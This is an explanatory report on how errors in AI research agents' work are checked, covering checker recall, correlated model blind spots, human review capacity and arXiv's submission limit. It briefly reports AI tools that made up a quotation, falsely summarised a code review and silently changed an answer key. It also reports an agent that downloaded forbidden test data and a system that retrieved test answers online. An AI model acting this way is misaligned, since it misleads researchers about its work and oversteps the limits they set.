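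A verified proof can also be impossible to follow. Torres describes a project to extract a readable argument from a verified proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The result is correct, but nobody yet understands the proof, so mathematicians can't learn from its method or use it elsewhere.

Most claims by research agents are empirical, and no proof can establish that artificial noise helps a classifier at new sites. Formal methods can still guarantee parts of the work. The ecologist could ask for a proof that the function that divides the recordings never puts one site in both the training and test sets, which would rule out one form of leakage however many recordings the agent adds later.

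### CRED and its planted errors

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors the best software misses in economics papers that estimate the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a law. They did this because their project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI between January and April 2026, and they could not have experts review them all.

CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) is a list of the types of error that a research paper can contain. A benchmark built from papers with planted errors of these types measures how many each checker finds. It has been used to test 80 configurations of models and software.

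Recall rose quickly. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the paper, found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 99 percent. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 papers each contain one serious error, and the checker raises no false alarms.

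| Errors found | Flawed papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Flawed share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 560 | 200 | 74% |
| Five in six | 133 | 200 | 40% |
| 99% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

A reader who trusted every paper that passed the best checker of February 2026 would be wrong two times in five, compared with about one time in 26 with the July checker.

The 99 percent applies to papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as agents' papers usually do. Even without this drop, a checker is less likely to find every error when there are more of them. If each paper has two errors and a checker has a five in six chance of finding each one independently, it finds both in only 69 percent of papers (5/6 × 5/6). The other 31 percent would still contain an error after the agent had fixed everything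 the checker found.

The benchmark also covers only errors in the CRED list, and a checker might do worse on types outside it. The checker's confidence scores were too inaccurate to use for deciding which papers a person should review.

An expert also judged whether reported errors were real, but only for Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when the researchers chose it. The checker that scored 99 percent therefore has no precision figure.

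Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist as reporting that the checker found errors in all of the 1,000 machine-written papers. In 842 of them it found at least one severe error, and some of these errors invalidated the headline result. The true number of papers with severe errors could be higher, because the checker misses some errors when there are several, or lower, because some of its reports may be false.

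The Economist also had the verification company Refine check 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person looked over the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues but found a grave error in only 10 percent of the papers. The two checks used different procedures, so the gap between 84 and 10 percent is only rough evidence that the published papers were more reliable.

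### When the error is the checker's own

In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in an audit of 50,000 published astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Durrett (2026) examined the audit's method in *In defense of astrophysics* and reached a much less dramatic conclusion.

Most of the 50,000 papers had received only a superficial screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and this screening found very little. The model had checked only 659 papers in depth, and all 872 of the listed "major errors" came from those 659.

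Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. The first claim was about a 2015 paper that simulated how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations only because the paper had mixed different calibrations, which are ways of converting measured light into chemical composition.

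Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The model's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration. Astrophysicists generally avoid this because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the paper, having co-written another that criticised the same claim.

Durrett concludes that many of the reported errors were the model's own and that experts could spot them quickly. This is convincing for the claims that Torrey examined, but we can't estimate what share of the 872 is false from a few claims in papers that one expert happened to know. Experts would need to check a random sample before the audit's total could be used as an error rate.

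Other experts have had better results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and long had doubts about.

The difference probably has more to do with the type of claim than with the model. A mathematician can follow a flagged step and see whether it fails. Whether a simulation matches observations well enough depends on what the field accepts, and the relevant knowledge may not be in the paper. *To Err Is Human* reached its 83 percent precision after excluding such questions.

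### Why a second checker may add little

One way to catch more errors is to use two checkers. If each misses one error in six and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error only one time in 36. Of the 800 flawed papers, 22 would then pass instead of 133.

But errors that are hard for one model are often hard for another. The chance that both miss an error depends on how strongly their misses are correlated:

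both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Flawed papers that pass, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 78 |
| 0.9 | 15.3% | 122 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 133 |

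At a correlation of 0.9, the second checker doubles the cost and catches only 11 more flawed papers.

Nobody has measured this correlation for research agents in general, but there are signs that it can be high. Maier reports that many agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. Torres describes a protein design competition in which one team assigned a separate agent to review the work. This helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. In CompMat-Bench, four different agents made the same mistake with a simulation file after reading the same manual.

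Combining models can still help. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups made up mostly of open-weight models were very cost-effective, which suggests that the models don't all miss the same errors. MoltJournal, another journal for agents, draws its reviewers from different model families where possible.

Shared blind spots can also make the literature seem to have fewer errors than it does. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes an AI search for counterexamples to the claims in new mathematics preprints. The search found major errors in 5.95 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in 1.46 percent of 137 papers from August and September.

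The second figure amounts to just two papers, so the drop is uncertain. If it is real, one likely reason is that more authors now run their drafts through a model before posting them, as many of Gehrunger's colleagues do, and remove the errors it detects. A later search with a similar model would then find fewer errors, even if the errors that models miss were as common as before.

Using different models also can't make up for missing information. Ten referees from ten companies that read only the paper's text would all miss that a script overwrites failed attempts with the correct answer. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues used a mathematically sound method to combine the verdicts of reviewers running on several models, but the panel still didn't reliably detect fabricated papers.

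*Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen 2026) quotes the method of a more elaborate check, an AI audit of 138 economics papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately and recomputed its main numbers from the original data. A third agent then tried to refute every alleged problem and discarded those it refuted.

This procedure uses different models and gives them access to the data, and trying to refute the objections should remove many false alarms. It works less well when all three agents share a mistake. For example, if none of them knew that astrophysicists avoid relying on a single calibration, two could raise the objection that Torrey rejected and the third could uphold it.

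## What must people still verify, and can they keep up?

The astrophysicist who rejected an AI audit's objection to a galaxy simulation relied on knowledge that was not in the paper. Few people know a given subject that well, and agents can produce work faster than those people can read it. Researchers disagree about whether a person should have to check an agent's work before others rely on it.

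### The case for a human check

One argument is that agents rarely question the path they have taken. In most of the runs that Fei and colleagues audited, the agent named a serious flaw in its own work but didn't fix it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) want scientists to choose the direction during the work. In their system, an agent tests one hypothesis on its own, then stops. The scientist reads the results, questions a second agent about the records, and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. They argue that without such judgment, a system "can produce more research without producing better science".

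Another argument for human checking is that models tend to miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Gusev and Bernal Neira oppose checking everything by hand, but accept that a person is less likely than another model to share an agent's mistakes.

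Suppose a paper contains 100 errors and a model finds 90 of them. A person who finds only 30 percent of each kind of error would still catch three of the remaining ten, while a second model that tends to miss the same kinds of error as the first might catch none.

A person must also take responsibility for the result. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, even if a language model wrote it. AlternativeTo reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced one-year bans for authors who submit low-quality AI-generated papers. Such bans can deter people, but not models, from submitting unchecked work.

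Human checks do catch errors. AI tools helped with the coding and analysis for *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models guess a writer's age. The tools produced a false summary of a code review, made up a quotation and changed an answer key without disclosing it. Manual checks found all three errors before publication. The study recommends that similar projects set aside time for such checks and report what they find. Its account doesn't show how many errors the checks missed.

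### The case against

After running agents, Gusev and Bernal Neira came to doubt that people need to review all of the agents' work. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Before any person had looked at the work, agents had found and corrected every error that the two researchers know of.

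The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Another agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the program and certified bounds for 203. People did not independently review the same material, so this does not show that agents review better than people.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also expect required human approval to become a formality. When a result took months to produce, its author had to understand it. A person can now approve far more agent-written work than they have read, and outsiders can't tell whether they reviewed it carefully or just signed off.

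One proposal is for experts to check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field would rely on agent review alone for a type of result only as long as these audits showed that agents judged it at least as well as people do.

Such an audit would need a fairly large sample. If 1 percent of claims are wrong, a sample of 300 has only about a 5 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Experts who found no wrong claims could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 percent. But if they recognised only 30 percent of the wrong claims they read, the true rate could be above 3 percent. Sampling also leaves most individual errors in place, so it is better suited to results that others can correct later than to those where one mistake could do serious harm.

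In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) run about ten thousand research agents and leave most of the checking to agents as well. One person sets budgets and invites proposals but assigns no tasks. Agents called skeptics compete for money to replicate or refute results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

One laboratory in this society reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30 percent less computation. Several laboratories tested the underlying claim, and their results disagreed. Independent agents can evidently expose such a disagreement, but no outside reviewer has yet examined the papers to settle it.

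### How good are human checkers?

People's own papers contain many errors. In psychology, a program called statcheck can find one kind automatically. It recalculates each p-value from the other statistics in the same sentence. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose a paper reports a t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.03. The correct p-value is about 0.07, so the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

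Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that reported p-values contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed the statistical conclusion. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found higher rates in a smaller sample of 430 articles, 63 percent and 20.5 percent respectively.

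Mistakes are common in machine-learning papers too. *To Err Is Human* applied its GPT-5 checker to 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of them, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor, but between 24 and 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue, had a mistake that might affect how readers interpret or reproduce the results.

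These figures are estimates, because experts rejected about one in six of the checker's reports, and the checker missed 40 percent of the errors planted in a separate test. Researchers may also have used language models for some of the later papers, so the count may include model errors as well as human ones.

Authors and peer reviewers had already read these papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in controlled trials, reviewers noticed between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. The best automated checkers have found a much larger share of planted errors, though in different papers.

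Queen and colleagues took a paper describing an agent's research on protein mutations, inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs, and gave eight human reviewers one hour each to find them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
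| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Four people who had only the paper and code found one inserted error in total. Some of their 20 other reports may describe real problems that the researchers had not planted. The second group had both more records and an agent to search them, so the study can't show which helped. The study was also very small, and the researchers were testing their own system.

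The study still suggests that access to an agent's code is of little use to a reviewer with an hour to read it. It also shows why the human reviewer matters. When the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency to one participant, the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew its objection.

People without research training can struggle to find an AI's errors even with a plain-language explanation. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's analyses of marketing data, warned them repeatedly that the AI makes mistakes and asked them to look for some. They often missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise.

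Experts often disagree about what counts as an error, so one may well reject an agent's method that another approves. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that agents had made them. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

### Trust in polished work

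Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, existed before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2012 review, mostly of systems that advise doctors, which found that relying too heavily on such advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgments. The bias is especially strong when people have a lot to think about. Fluent explanations may make it worse by making the advice seem more credible.

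A reviewer's standards can also slip over time. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language-model answers increasingly tolerated speculative content as "good enough". The study suggests that fatigue from this demanding work contributed to the change.

These studies do not show how much automation bias affects scientists who check research agents. The marketing professionals might have missed the same flaws in a colleague's analysis, and the study's main finding does not include that comparison. A direct test would give scientists the same papers with planted errors and tell half of the scientists that an agent wrote them.

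Readers can also trust an agent too little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make an error. A reader who finds one untraceable number in an agent's paper might likewise reject a sound result. Yet most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker could not certify were traceable.

Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. In the earlier example, the person catches three errors that the model missed, but only by reading the paper independently. Someone who looks only at the model's 90 reports will catch none of those three.

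### More work than people can read

In a few weeks, the agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira produced enough material for 45 papers and eight proposed programmes of experiments. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. The two researchers estimated the time needed to check it all:

53 items × 3 working days = 159 working days

That is more than seven months of full-time work for one person. If the agents needed four weeks, or 20 working days, it would take eight full-time reviewers to keep up with them. The three days are an assumption, which Gusev and Bernal Neira think is probably too low for a paper-length draft. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but that does not show how much of the rest is sound.

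Other projects have the same difficulty. Human reviewers read 33 of the 86 papers that Google's ScientistTwo wrote. In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 46 percent of those who save time with AI reported spending more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, though the results do not suggest that checking usually takes up all of it.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

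On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month in all subjects. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

This does not prove that the limit failed. October has one more day than September, and the number of papers per day rose by only about 1 percent, from 1,345 to 1,360. Without the limit, it might have risen faster. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) also points out an obvious gap in the limit. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

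Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that volunteers' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month, because arXiv based the limit on the time they have. Papers that arXiv rejects also count towards the limit. She accepts that moderators are under heavy pressure, but thinks that people who use AI to get from a question to a result in days are still doing human science.

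The limit reduces how much moderators have to read, but it applies equally to careful and careless papers, so a researcher with ten sound results has to wait even though someone else can submit two unchecked papers.

### What journals and archives require

Journals generally don't accept an AI tool as an author and require people to disclose its use. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had received many review articles that offered little insight and were probably written by AI. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so the rule doesn't apply to most of the work that research agents do.

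Researchers can disclose in detail how they used and checked AI output, but readers have to take their word for it. A checklist that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers how far the work was automated, whether a person reviewed each output, and who that person was. The researchers answered that they had automated the data collection, and that they had reviewed and approved all the code and text they used from Claude.

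Authors also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who stayed silent. In another experiment, about four in five participants did not mention that a model had helped them write. A disclosure rule may therefore put honest authors at a disadvantage.

A run record is better evidence than a declaration because others can inspect it. Ding and colleagues' checklist for reviewers, which is still a proposal, links each possible fault to the record needed to detect it, such as random seeds, execution traces and the rule for choosing which result to report. Gusev and Bernal Neira's plan, also still a proposal, is for journals, preprint servers and funders to support papers that label each claim as checked by a machine, an agent, a sampling audit or a person.

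### Where a person's check is worth most

To help people who can't check everything choose what to check, the table lists six places in a research project where a human check would catch a common error. It also shows how far researchers have tested each check.

| Human check | Error it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question and the criterion for success before the run | Experiments that cannot answer the question; convenient measures | Partly tested |
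| Keep the test data out of the agent's reach | Data leakage and metric gaming | Tested |
| Choose the baseline | Unfair comparisons | Proposed |
| Trace a sample of numbers to the files | Misattributed and invented results | Tested in audits, not in routine review |
| Compare the conclusion with the evidence | Overclaiming | Partly tested; experts often disagree |
| Repeat the experiment physically | Faults in the data, simulation or measurement | Tested on human research; mostly proposed for agents |

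In the bird-song study, the ecologist would set the question and the criterion in advance by stating that the classifier has to work at new sites and that an improvement of less than one point doesn't matter. The agent then couldn't switch to an easier question after seeing its results.

Queen and colleagues compared an agent that chose its own hypotheses with one that a scientist steered. Both agents built programs to predict how mutations affect proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 with the scientist and 0.531 without, and the steered agent's program did better on 134 of 217 datasets. The difference is statistically significant across datasets, but each agent was run only once, so the difference may be due to a lucky start in one run rather than to the steering.

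An economist who used the same system to study insurance costs wanted to describe patterns in survey data, but repeatedly had to correct the agent when it tried to draw conclusions about causes. Clear criteria do not prevent such errors by themselves. The agents in *Into the Unknown* knew every criterion in advance, but none of their papers met them all.

Queen and colleagues found that their agent had downloaded the test data for the protein task even though they had told it not to. An audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The team then restored the last state before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. They also excluded the result of Kosmos, another system in the comparison, because it had retrieved the test answers from the internet.

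Technical barriers work better, as Atinafu and Cohen showed with their scripted attacks. A person has to decide what to block, but software can then enforce the decision. It would be even safer for the ecologist to record birds at new sites after the agent has finished, since the agent could not have found those recordings anywhere.

An ecologist who knows which recognition program field stations already use can make it the baseline for the agent's classifier and require the agent to tune both equally. In the society run by Asaria and colleagues, one laboratory noticed that the same kind of result led to different verdicts depending on how it counted computation. The agents had proposed building a large model from a smaller, already trained one, and the amount of computation saved depended on whether training the small model counted. Someone has to settle such questions before seeing which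 method wins. Equal tuning has a sound statistical basis, but researchers have yet to test whether agents make fewer unfair comparisons when a person picks the baseline.

A reviewer can pick numbers from a paper at random, add the main ones from the abstract, and ask which run produced each. If one number in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong number 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The two annotators who traced numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues agreed on most labels, so people can apply the method consistently. But the method requires the agent's files, and the annotators were members of the research team rather than busy referees.

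Checking the conclusion depends most on expertise. The original researcher who called one agent's claim "a huge leap" knew that six failed detectors could not rule out every other design. But the weak agreement among statisticians suggests that one expert's approval is not enough for an important claim. A second expert should judge it without seeing the first one's verdict.

An agent's code, data and paper can agree perfectly while the simulation behind them is wrong, and only physical replication with new measurements can expose the error. Peer-reviewed human work has often failed replication. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, large projects reproduced 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics.

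Results from physical experiments also need checking. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. The robots had mixed and heated real materials, but the claim that they had made these compounds depended on interpreting the measurements correctly. A useful replication therefore needs an independent analysis as well as a second experiment.
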